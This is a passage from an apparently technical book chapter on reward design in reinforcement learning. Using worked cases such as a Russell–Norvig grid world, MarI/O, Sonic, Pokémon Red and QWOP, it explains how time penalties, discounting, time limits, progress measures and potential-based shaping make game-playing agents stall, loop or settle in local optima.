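The wolf's learning algorithm was far from perfect. A world small enough to solve exactly shows what a time penalty does to a perfect agent. A well-known example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square from the left in the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent bumps into the wall or the edge, it stays where it is.

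Every square except the exits gives a reward $r$. Gao's lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021), describe how the best policy changes with $r$, using the same grid drawn upside down. The range in the third row of the table comes from *Sequential decision problems and MDPs*, slides adapted from Russell's.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, usually even if it is the −1 |
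| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 and accept the risk of slipping into the −1 |
| −0.0480 to −0.0274 | Go the long way round from most squares near the −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of entering the −1 at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. The slides start the fourth range at −0.0218 instead of −0.0221, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

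At the harshest setting, the agent walks along the bottom row and up into the −1 exit, because that exit is four moves from the start and the +1 exit is five. If moves never slipped, the extra move would be worth making unless its penalty exceeded 2 points, the difference between the exits. At the mildest setting, the agent is so cautious that it looks broken. On the square beside the −1 exit, it pushes against the wall behind it, because a step straight towards the +1 exit would have a 10 per cent chance of slipping into the −1 exit. Each push has a 20 per cent chance of sliding the agent up or down to safety, so it needs five attempts on average, for a total penalty of at most about 0.11 points.

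*Exercise 17.7*, from the same textbook, asks students to find all the thresholds and hints that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with $r$. The reason is the formula $G + cT$ again. If a policy collects $E$ from the exits on average and takes $N$ steps on average, its value is

$$V = E + rN$$

Plotted against $r$, a policy's expected return is a straight line whose slope $N$ is the policy's average episode length. The best policy at any $r$ is the one with the highest line, and each threshold is a point where two lines cross. Raising the time penalty lowers $r$, and the lines of policies with longer episodes drop faster. Whenever a perfect agent switches policies as the penalty rises, it therefore switches to one with shorter episodes on average, though these episodes aren't necessarily better.

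If the designer wants the agent to reach the +1, a step cost above 1.6284 is a specification failure. The agent is already playing as well as the reward allows, so longer training, which helped the wolf, would not change its behavior.

### Agents that put off the end

In the last row of the table, the agent is rewarded only for surviving. It receives a positive reward at every step until it takes either exit, so the best policy is to avoid both exits forever.

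Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stays alive. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the robot was trained without discounting, using the common reinforcement-learning method PPO, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus. Hopping without falling would have earned more, because it brings the same bonus plus the reward for distance. An agent that also received the remaining time as an input learned to hop under the same reward, so the first agent had failed to find a better behavior that was available. The bonus favored standing still over attempts to hop, since a robot that falls loses all the bonuses still to come.

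The most famous program to stall had no survival reward. Tom Murphy wrote it to play games for the NES, a Nintendo console of the 1980s, and it paused Tetris just before losing. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* attributes this to the pursuit of high scores, but *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes an objective built from values in the console's memory. Murphy recorded himself playing each game briefly, and the program searched the 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to go up during the recording. In Super Mario Bros., these might be the world, the level and the position on the screen. The program combined many lists of such bytes into its objective. It then tried about 40 short sequences of button presses at a time, estimated how each might turn out by playing on from it in various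 ways, and kept the most promising.

In Tetris, the program cleared no lines, and Murphy judged its stacking to be worse than random. Each placed piece earns a few points, so the program may have treated dropping pieces quickly as progress. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused and never resumed.

Murphy's explanation for pausing comes from another game, Bubble Bobble, in which some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept advancing during a pause. The program probably counted this as modest progress. The objectives learned for Tetris also seem to have included counters that rise with every frame. If those kept running during a pause, which Murphy doesn't report, the objective contained a small survival reward that nobody had written into it. Even without that reward, pausing would score higher than a loss that lowered other bytes.

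Pausing was reasonable given the board. The program's main mistakes came earlier, when it stacked the pieces so badly that every way of continuing led to a loss. Clearing lines would have earned more points and kept the game going, so the program seems to have failed mostly because it could not search far enough ahead. Pausing also helped it in Bubble Bobble. The program wasted its first lives, perhaps because dying was a fast way to return the character to its starting corner. On its last life it played more carefully and paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while it tried random continuations. When it found a good one, it resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

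The pause button was available only because Murphy's recordings included pressing START to get into the game. He was reluctant to ban it and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

An agent can also stall without a pause button. In a Reddit discussion, DIAMBRA_AIArena, the account of a platform for training agents on fighting games, described an agent that had learned a sequence of moves to trick its scripted opponent and let the clock run out. The agent received no specific reward for this, but its total reward was higher in the long run. Standing still would not have worked, because the opponent then chases the player and wins. In most fighting games, the fighter with more health wins when time expires. If that rule applied, the agent was winning legitimately, with a tactic human players also use, though someone who wanted a lively fight would still call it an exploit. DIAMBRA_AIArena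 thought such discoveries could help find loopholes in a game's computer opponents, much as Chan and colleagues did with FIFA-99.

### Discounting as a preference about time

Even a reward without a time term can make an agent hurry or stall, because discounting gives later rewards and penalties less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the weights of all future steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a rough measure of the agent's horizon, or how far ahead it looks. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps. An Atari agent that chooses an action every fourth frame, like those of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, makes 15 decisions per second, so its horizon is about 7 seconds. A designer who picks 0.99 because it is the usual value may not notice how short that is. At 0.999, the horizon is a little over a minute.

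Gao says the discount can also be read as the chance that there will be a next step. A discount of 0.99 then describes a player who believes the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step.

Discounting shrinks future rewards and penalties alike. At 15 decisions per second and a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward of 10 points that is 20 seconds away is worth about 0.5 now, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner, as it would under a time penalty. But a loss of 1 point that can be postponed by 10 seconds counts for only 0.22, so an agent that is about to lose gains by stalling, as it would under a survival reward.

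The discount can also change whether crashing into the rock is the wolf's better choice. At the same settings, the time penalty is 0.0067 points per decision, and the discounted penalties for an endless chase total only 0.67 points. That is less than the 1-point penalty for an immediate crash, so crashing would never be the better choice. If the wolf decided only once per second, the total for an endless chase would be 10 points, and crashing could again be better. ChinAI gives neither the discount nor the number of decisions per second, though both affect the incentive as much as the three published rewards do.

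For similar reasons, a small survival reward doesn't always keep an agent in the game if it discounts future rewards. With a reward of $r$ per step, staying in the grid world forever is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, or $100r$ at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent next to the +1 exit would therefore leave if the reward per step were less than 0.01.

Some designers use a short horizon on purpose. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes SafeLife, an environment in which an agent earns reward for creating patterns of living cells. Agents that were still exploring usually destroyed their patterns later by accident. With a discount close to 1, the creation and the destruction would have had nearly equal weight, and the agent would not have built anything. The designers kept the discount at 0.97, a horizon of about 33 steps, so destruction that came 50 steps after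 creation would count for only about a fifth as much. The lower discount gets the agent to start building, but gives it little incentive to preserve its patterns.

### What a time limit changes

A time limit caps the total of a constant per-step penalty or reward. If the wolf's episodes had lasted at most 10 seconds, the worst chase would have lost it 1 point, and crashing would never have been better. Likewise, an agent that stalls to collect a survival reward of $c$ per step can collect at most $c$ times the limit in steps.

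Time limits can also create incentives. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the limit is part of the game from tasks in which it only serves to give the agent fresh starting positions during training. If the limit is part of the game, the best action can depend on the time left. Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for +1, but after jumping it is trapped and loses 1 point at every step. The best strategy is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time is left cannot learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

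In Hopper, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The leap gains distance, and the agent loses no reward for the fall that would follow because the episode is over. This is good play if the designer wants the longest distance in 300 steps, but a specification failure if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping. The time limit produces that failure, since the reward for each step is the same in both cases.

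If the limit is only there for training, the algorithm has to treat running out of time differently from dying. Many reinforcement-learning methods update their estimate for a situation towards a target $y$, made up of the reward just received and the estimated value of the next situation $s'$:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the game has really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

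A common mistake is to use the first line for timeouts as well, which treats them as if nothing came after them. Pardo and colleagues call the correct version partial-episode bootstrapping. With it, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

They also tested three agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move lost the agent 1 point, standing still lost it nothing, and an episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that could see the time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stood still. An agent that could not see the time, and that treated timeouts as endings, always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not reach it in time. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50. Only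 the first agent maximised its return within three steps, though it might look lazy to an observer.

Partial-episode bootstrapping, the correction for training time limits, has a side effect in games like the wolf's. If the algorithm treats a timeout as an ending, a failed chase incurs at most the penalties up to the limit. With bootstrapping, the agent also counts the penalties it would have received afterwards, so a 10-second limit no longer keeps it from learning to hit the rock to end the game early.

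A time limit also affects whether the agent finds the goal at all. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies minimum-time tasks, in which the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. In a version of Ball-in-Cup, where the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, the number of times an untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps varied substantially with the time limit. A longer limit gives the agent more time to explore in each attempt, but with a fixed budget of steps it also means fewer fresh starts. The paper therefore recommends treating the limit as a setting that the learning system can adjust, not as a fixed part of the problem. In the paper's formulation, changing the limit doesn't change the task, because the definition of an episode doesn't depend on the limit.

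## Progress measures and reward shaping

A progress measure is a number that represents how far an agent has advanced towards its goal, such as distance run, checkpoints passed or new places visited. Some designers use it as the whole fitness function, as with distance in the running game QWOP, and others add it to a reward for winning.

Progress measures tend to fail in two ways. If an agent gains points for approaching the goal and loses none for moving away, it can earn points for the same progress repeatedly. If the route doubles back, for example because the key to a door on the right lies far to the left, the measure rewards moving in the wrong direction. The obvious fix for the first problem is to subtract points for every step back, but the agent then loses points on necessary detours, which can easily make the second problem worse.

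### The fitness line in MarI/O

SethBling's *MarI/O*, a script from 2015, evolves neural networks to play Super Mario World, where most levels run from left to right. It uses NEAT with a population of 300. Each network receives a grid of 13 by 13 tiles around Mario, with solid tiles marked 1 and enemies −1, and chooses its buttons anew every five frames. At the end of a run, the script calculates

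$$\text{fitness} = x_{\max} - \frac{f}{2} + B$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the furthest Mario got to the right, in pixels, and $f$ is the number of frames the run lasted. The finishing bonus $B$ is 1,000 if $x_{\max}$ is above 4,816 and 0 otherwise. Because only the furthest point counts, a player can't earn the same distance twice, and walking back costs nothing except time.

The console runs at about 60 frames per second, so each second costs 30 points, or almost two tiles of 16 pixels. But waiting costs more than that because of the way a run ends. The script has no test for death or for being stuck. It simply stops the run when Mario has gone too long without a new furthest point, and the allowance grows with the time already played. If Mario makes his last advance at frame $f_0$, the run continues for roughly another $f_0/3 + 25$ frames, and the script subtracts points for those as well. The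 fitness is then

$$\text{fitness} \approx x_{\max} - \tfrac{2}{3} f_0 - 13 + B$$

A second of waiting before the furthest point therefore costs 40 points, or two and a half tiles.

Suppose a player ducks into a hole for three seconds while a Bullet Bill, a flying projectile, passes overhead. It loses 120 points for the time, but more than makes up for them if it then gets much further. If it instead takes one more second to advance five tiles and then falls into a pit, it has gained 80 points for distance and lost 160 for time, so it ranks 80 points below a player that ran straight into the projectile. Waiting only raises fitness once the player can also handle the next stretch of the level.

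Careful players that finish can also score lower than players that die, because the finishing bonus offsets only 25 seconds of play. A player that reaches the end after 100 seconds scores about 1,800, while one that covers 4,000 pixels in 40 seconds and then dies scores almost 2,400. Finishing quickly scores higher than either, so a population that never finishes is still a search failure. But selection has to work with players like these two, and the fitness function ranks the finisher below the one that dies.

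Both the clock and the rule that ends a run make detours harder. Climbing a ledge or going back to try another path earns nothing until Mario passes his previous furthest point. After 20 seconds of play, the script allows only about seven seconds without progress, so a player can't finish a ten-second detour. The same detour becomes possible after about 29 seconds of play.

Hobbyists ran into some of these problems. In a forum thread with posts by tom_mai78101 and Masterjun, NachtRaben joked about counting how often the player jumped off a cliff in the Yoshi's Island 3 level before it learned to go up. Another user thought the script put far too much pressure on players to have the highest fitness. The script deletes a species whose best score has not improved for 15 generations, unless that score is the overall record. One alternative in the thread based fitness on the tiles a player had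 seen, which should give some credit for going up or left. NachtRaben twice beat Yoshi's Island 3 in under 250 generations with another programmer's version, but the user who then switched to counting tiles found that his player got stuck at walls in Yoshi's Island 1.

Agents can stall for reasons other than how the fitness function treats time. Foley and Kuhn (2015), in *A Comparison of Genetic Algorithms using Super Mario Bros*, evolved players for a Mario clone, with fitness based only on the distance covered, summed over 25 levels. Their best NEAT player covered 86.9 per cent of the total distance. On a level outside the training set, one of their NEAT champions crouched on a block 6 per cent of the way in and stayed there until time ran out. The fitness function didn't penalise waiting, but by stopping there the player still missed out on the other 94 per cent of the distance. Foley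 and Kuhn attribute such stalls to poor generalisation, since the spots where the players got stuck posed very little challenge.

### Sonic levels that go left

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark for OpenAI from 58 levels of three Sonic the Hedgehog games. The reward at each step is the change in Sonic's horizontal position, scaled so that the rewards for reaching the end of any level total 9,000 points. Finishing also earns a bonus that starts at 1,000 points and falls linearly to zero at 4,500 steps (five minutes), so each second of delay reduces it by 3.3 points. Relative to the length of the level, MarI/O's 40-point penalty for the same delay is more than 20 times as large, and it also applies to players who never finish.

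Sonic loses as many points by going left as he gains by going right, so he can't profit from running back and forth. But some levels require him to go left. In Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, the player runs right, has to turn back, and then runs right again before passing the earlier furthest point. This detour takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, and brings no net gain. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Nichol and colleagues used for PPO, the first new points after the detour are worth only 1 to 5 per cent of their value at the moment of turning back, while the losses for going left come immediately and count almost in full.

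Nichol and colleagues therefore trained these agents on a modified reward, which gave points only when an agent passed its furthest position so far in the episode. This is the measure MarI/O used, but given out step by step during play. The modified reward considerably improved the performance of Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action. Agents no longer lost points for going left, but as Nichol and colleagues note, the reward still contained no information about when or how to go back.

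After training jointly on all 47 training levels, a single PPO agent scored about 9,870 points on Emerald Hill, Act 1, which is close to the maximum. On Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, it scored about 1,340, which corresponds to getting roughly 15 per cent of the way through the level. The paper doesn't report where the agent stopped, and it also scored poorly on many levels without such a famous detour.

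On Hydrocity Zone, Act 1, all three Rainbow runs ended training with the same score of 867, which suggests that they got stuck in the same place. A much cruder program called JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge) reached about 3,900 without using the screen. JERK holds right for 100 steps with occasional jumps. If its total reward hasn't risen, it goes left for 70 steps, jumping periodically, and then tries again. It also replays its best sequences of moves more and more often. Human players averaged about 7,150 on the level, so higher scores were possible and the Rainbow agents failed to find them. Nobody tested whether going left explains JERK's higher score on this level. Across all eleven test levels, JERK averaged only 1,904 points, compared with 2,749 for Rainbow and 7,438 for humans.

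### A bicycle that went round in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance before it could practise steering. To help it, they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing none on the other half. The CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon in a similar way, but here the designers had added the reward themselves.

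Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away. If reaching the goal carries no extra reward, a straight ride earns 1,000 points. A lap of a circle 20 metres across is about 63 metres long and earns 20 points, so circling overtakes the straight ride after 50 laps, or a little over three kilometres. In a long enough episode, circling earns more, which is a specification failure. In a shorter episode, or with heavy discounting, riding straight earns more, and an agent that circles has settled on a lower-scoring behaviour that an unsteady rider finds first.

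Subtracting a point for each metre travelled in the opposite direction would reduce the reward for a full lap to zero. The Sonic benchmark's original reward does this for horizontal distance. In 1999, three researchers worked out a general rule for which added rewards are safe in this sense.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential, a number $\Phi(s)$ that the designer assigns to every situation $s$. It could be the distance covered, or minus the distance still to go. When the agent moves from situation $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward

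$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, this is just the change in potential. A rider who goes from 100 metres away to 80 and back again gets +20 and then −20. Over a whole episode of $N$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. Without discounting, a loop ends where it began and adds exactly nothing. With discounting and no end to the episode, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the start, so the agent can't change it.

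The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, models in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that adding a potential-based reward to a discounted process leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The long-run value of every action in a situation $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the ranking of all other policies by return also stays the same.

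The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward depends only on the situation, the action and the next situation, and preserves the best policies whatever the game's rules and original rewards are, then it must have the potential-based form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward. Other added rewards may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer would have to know enough about the game to check. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack this form. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975.

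With discounting, the extra rewards around a loop may not cancel exactly. Take a rider 1,000 metres from the goal, with a potential of −1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99. If the rider stands still, the extra reward at every step is $0.99 \times (-1000) + 1000 = 10$ points. This doesn't favour idling, because the discounted extra rewards add up to 1,000 points whether the rider idles forever or goes straight to the goal, where the potential is zero. Single steps of a loop, or even a whole loop, can therefore bring a positive extra reward without giving the agent a reason to go round again.

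If the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best, it is useful only for its effect on learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved that giving a learner potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its initial estimates of each action's value. Shaping thus amounts to a first guess about which situations are good. This can save a lot of exploration when the guess is good, but otherwise the learner has to unlearn it.

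So the theorem doesn't make horizontal distance a good guide in Labyrinth Zone. With that potential, a perfect agent would still take the detour, because later gains outweigh the points lost along the way, but an agent that is still learning loses points as soon as it turns left. A potential that measured distance along the route would rise during the detour too, but the designer would have to know the route to define it.

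### What remains for evolution

Most games end, so the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example. From a state with potential 0, the agent can end the episode in two ways. One ending is worth 0 points and has potential 1,000, and the other is worth 100 points and has potential 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending worth 0 points.

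The problem is that the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in the situation where an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The last step then takes back all the potential the agent has built up. The same situation can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes that pass through it. An earlier suggestion was to leave out the extra reward on the final step, but this does not work because the agent would keep whatever potential it had just before. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also sets the final potential to zero, for more complicated shaping rewards.

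This repair removes the differences in score that an evolutionary algorithm would need. Suppose that in the earlier platform level, fitness is 1 for reaching the flag and the potential is the distance in metres. Ada's episode ended at 40 metres, Cleo's at 30 and Ben's at 15. If the potential is set to zero at the end, each player's extra rewards add up to $0 - 0 = 0$, and all three tie at zero, as they did without the extra rewards. If the final potential is kept, the extra rewards add up to 40, 30 and 15 points, which amounts to using distance as the fitness, with all the same faults.

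A reinforcement learner can use the same extra rewards because it receives 10 points right after each successful jump and loses them only at the end. An algorithm that selects on episode totals gets no information about this timing. Discounting doesn't help, since the extra total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every player with the same start. If players start from different positions, the extra total differs between them by luck alone, which adds noise to the selection. The evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues also learns from totals, so it has the same problem.

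*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) applies the point about ties to reinforcement learning. If only the goal gives reward and final potentials are zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. The paper therefore keeps nonzero final potentials to speed up learning, which gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the agent then no longer optimises the original return.

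How much this matters depends on the game. In the platform level, the flag is also the point with the highest potential, so a player who always finishes still has the highest score. But when outcomes depend on chance, adding the final potential can reverse the ranking of imperfect players. Suppose one player always runs 90 metres and falls into the last pit, while another reaches the flag half the time and otherwise falls into the first pit after 10 metres. The original fitness gives the second player an average of 0.5 and the first 0. With final potentials and a flag worth 1 point, the second player averages 55.5 and the first 90. The flag would have to be worth more than 70 points for the second player to score higher.

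A designer using evolution therefore can't guide players who never reach the goal and also guarantee that the guidance won't change the ranking. A reasonable compromise is to make the goal worth far more than any amount of progress. This can keep the ranking of winners and losers roughly right, but it doesn't stop a distance measure from leading players into a dead end.

### Exploring and healing in Pokémon Red

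Many designers of reinforcement-learning agents also do without the guarantee. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the first fifth or so of a Game Boy adventure in which the player explores a large map and fights battles with a team of creatures. They used PPO and four rewards:

- 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story
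- 0.005 points for each map square the agent had not yet visited in the episode
- 2.5 points times the fraction of its maximum health that a creature regains
- a reward for the team's levels, which grows more slowly once the levels add up to more than 22

An episode lasted 10,240 steps, plus 2,048 for each completed event. The table compares some of the agents with 30 playthroughs by skilled humans. Brock is the first major opponent, and Cerulean City comes after a long cave. The agent started with the creature Squirtle unless the table lists a different one.

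| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 100% | 23 | 1,997 |
| Standard agent | 99% | 85% | 13 | 4,275 |
| No exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Ten times the exploration reward | 4% | 0% | 0 | 3,284 |
| Starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 | 4,787 |

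Without the exploration reward, the agent hardly left its starting point. The agent can earn this reward only once per square, so circling over the same squares earns nothing more. When the reward was ten times larger, the agent did almost nothing but explore, avoiding even battles and menus to save steps.

This looks like a reward that favours wandering, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. The standard agent completed about 35 more events and visited about 1,000 more squares. Under the larger exploration reward, playing like the standard agent would have earned roughly 70 points more from events and 50 more from new squares. The wandering agent had probably missed a better way of collecting its own reward, helped by a discount factor of 0.997, which gives it a horizon of about 333 steps. Events also lengthen the episode, so skipping battles left it less time to explore. (The figures come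 from the point in training at which each agent did best on the story, and it may have covered more ground at other times.)

The healing reward has the same flaw as the bicycle reward. The agent gains points when its creatures recover health and loses none when they take damage. With Bulbasaur, it learned to fight wild Zubats in the cave before Cerulean City. Both creatures have moves that drain health from their opponent, so the battles continued almost indefinitely and produced repeated healing rewards. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center to collect another healing reward. In some runs with different starting conditions, agents fought near their home town and had the player character's mother heal the team.

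The Zubat loop may be a specification failure, because it probably earned more reward than a human playthrough. Humans completed about 20 more events than the Bulbasaur agent, worth 40 points, but healed about 376 fewer times per episode. The agent's extra heals were worth more than those 40 points if the average heal restored more than about 4 per cent of a creature's health, which seems likely. However, the humans stopped after Cerulean City, and someone who played for as long as the agent might have earned more.

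A potential equal to 2.5 times the team's total health fraction would subtract as much reward for damage as it adds for healing, so the loop would bring no net gain. Pleines and colleagues report no run with such a reward, but they did try removing the healing reward. This got the agent playing with Bulbasaur to Cerulean City in 26 per cent of episodes, but the standard agent beat Misty, the second major opponent, in only 7 per cent of episodes, down from 27. The standard agent had almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, where the player also reappears after a defeat, so it had to walk back much further each time.

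When the agents could choose their first creature, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle and two steps closer than Bulbasaur, so the rewards for choosing it came slightly sooner. The battle with Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, and with a discount factor of 0.997, a reward that distant keeps only about 0.01% of its value.

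The agent trained without the reward for levels did best, averaging 4.6 out of 7 milestones against 4.2 for the standard agent, but results varied too much between runs for the difference to be strong evidence. Pleines and colleagues expect that refining the rewards further would risk new exploits. A year later, *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) still describes training on the game as brittle, with agents that repeat the same actions, keep opening menus or wander about despite heavy shaping. The PokeRL system has several layers of protection against such loops and covers the game only up to the first battle with the player's rival.

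## Local optima: the one-kneed runners of QWOP

QWOP is a browser game that Bennett Foddy released in 2008. The player controls a sprinter in a 100-metre race with four keys. Q and W move his thighs, and O and P move his calves. The sprinter is limp and falls easily, and the game ends when his head or a hand touches the ground. The track is straight, so distance is a much safer measure of progress than in a Sonic level that doubles back. Most programs that learn or evolve to play QWOP end up moving like beginners, dropping onto one knee and scraping along the track while kicking with the free leg. The fastest human players run upright with long strides and finish in less than half the time.

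### Why the knee is hard to leave

Let $J(x)$ be the average score of a behaviour $x$, and let $N(x)$ be its neighbourhood, meaning all the behaviours that the search can reach from $x$ in one small step. Then $x$ is a local optimum, in the sense that matters here, if

$$J(x') < J(x) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ in } N(x), \quad\text{but}\quad J(x^*) > J(x) \ \text{ for some } x^* \text{ elsewhere}$$

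A search that only accepts improvements stops at $x$ and never reaches $x^*$. If some neighbours score the same as $x$, a search that also accepts equal scores can move through them and may find a way out.

A behaviour's neighbourhood depends on the search algorithm as well as the game. Changing one key press at a time reaches different behaviours from swapping half of one runner's key presses for another runner's, so a behaviour can be a local optimum for the first method but not for the second.

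In QWOP, a sprinter on one knee has a low centre of gravity and a wide stance, so he rarely falls. To stride, he has to get off the knee, push off with the back foot, swing the other leg forward and land on it in time. In *How to run*, a guide for speedrunners, Monoscopic tells players to alternate between pressing W and O together and pressing Q and P together. A scooting runner who adopts only part of this technique is likely to fall over, so all the parts have to change together before the score goes up.

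### Key presses in a loop

In *Evolving QWOP Gaits*, Ray, Gordon and Vaucher (2014) evolved players for the real game, using a program that pressed the keys and read the score off the screen. Each candidate was a fixed sequence of key presses that could not change in response to the game. The program repeated the sequence until the sprinter fell, finished the race or ran out of time.

They tried two ways to encode a sequence. The first was a list of key presses, key releases and 150-millisecond pauses. A key stays down until it is released, so changing one character can alter the effect of many later ones. In the second, each letter stood for one of the 16 combinations of the four keys, held for 150 milliseconds. An example in the paper has 40 letters, so it repeats every six seconds.

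The fitness was zero if the sprinter fell, however far he had got. Otherwise it was the distance in metres.

Ray and colleagues compared three configurations. The first started with the best 16 of 390 random runners, and in every generation the children replaced the whole population. More than half of the children failed, and the population never did better than the best random runners. The second configuration let a child survive only if it outperformed the worst of the three candidates from which the algorithm had picked its parents, and this change alone made the scores rise.

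The third configuration gave the best results. It used the 16-letter code and started with the best 30 of 500 random runners, arranged on a grid. Each runner mated with its fittest neighbour, and a child replaced its parent only if it performed better. A successful runner's traits can only spread slowly through such a grid, which should preserve some variety.

Two openings almost always took over the population, even on the grid. Pressing Q and O together drops the sprinter onto his left knee with the right leg stretched out in front, and pressing W and P together drops him onto the right knee. Ray and colleagues call this a "stability gene". The fastest recorded human players open with W and O instead, which makes the sprinter push off with the back foot and raise the other knee. This opening quickly died out whenever it appeared in the population.

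In the 16-letter code, a single mutation can turn one opening into the other by replacing the letter for Q and O with the letter for W and O. But the other letters of an evolved sequence suit a sprinter who is already on his knee, so a mutant with the faster opening would probably fall and have a fitness of zero. The loop makes this worse, because the opening repeats every few seconds during the run. Ray and colleagues suggest evolving the opening separately from the part that repeats.

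Chance also made striding less likely to evolve. The sprinter's body settles under gravity at the start of each game, and small differences then grow, so the same sequence rarely gave the same score twice. In early generations, a runner could score well in one trial and crash in the next. Because any fall meant a fitness of zero, the runners that fell least often survived.

Evolution still improved the runners after they dropped to one knee. They scooted at first, and in later generations most hopped on one knee while kicking the free leg forward. The best gait finished the race in about 2 minutes, while the human record reported in the paper was 51 seconds.

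Nobody has proved that the hop is a local optimum. That would require testing all 600 one-letter mutants of a 40-letter sequence (40 positions with 15 alternatives each), with several runs per mutant because results vary by chance. Thirty generations of 30 runners already took more than 20 hours. The evidence for a local optimum is that population after population converged on kneeling and the alternative opening disappeared each time.

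There may also be no fixed loop that does much better. Ray and colleagues think that following the W and O opening with a stable gait is probably impossible without seeing the sprinter. If so, the one-kneed hop might be close to the best a blind runner can do, and the search would never find a striding gait, however long it ran. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that could not see pellets had a similar handicap. Both count as search failures when scores are compared, but only giving the player more information could fix them.

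### Adding speed to distance

Jones, Al-Saad and Vavishta (2023), in *Genetic Algorithms for Evolution of QWOP Gaits*, tried to get faster runners with a different fitness function. They argue that distance alone favours runners who are very stable but very slow. Average speed alone has the opposite fault, because it favours a sprinter who takes one lunging step and crashes. A lunge of 2 metres in one second, for example, comes to 120 metres per minute, almost as fast as a complete race in 48 seconds. Their compromise uses the distance $d$ in metres and the time $m$ in minutes:

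$$F = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } d < 10 \\ d + \dfrac{d}{m} & \text{if } d \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

The second line is distance plus average speed. Speed counts only once a runner is 10 metres down the track, and a runner who falls keeps the points for distance.

Each trial took about six and a half hours and consisted of 1,000 runs of the game, each lasting at most 45 seconds. Jones and colleagues could run only five trials per configuration and call their results preliminary. The table shows the average fitness of the best runner for four ways of writing down the key presses. Trials of all four started from the best 25 of 500 random runners.

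| What the code can describe | Average best fitness | Standard deviation between trials |
|---|---|---|
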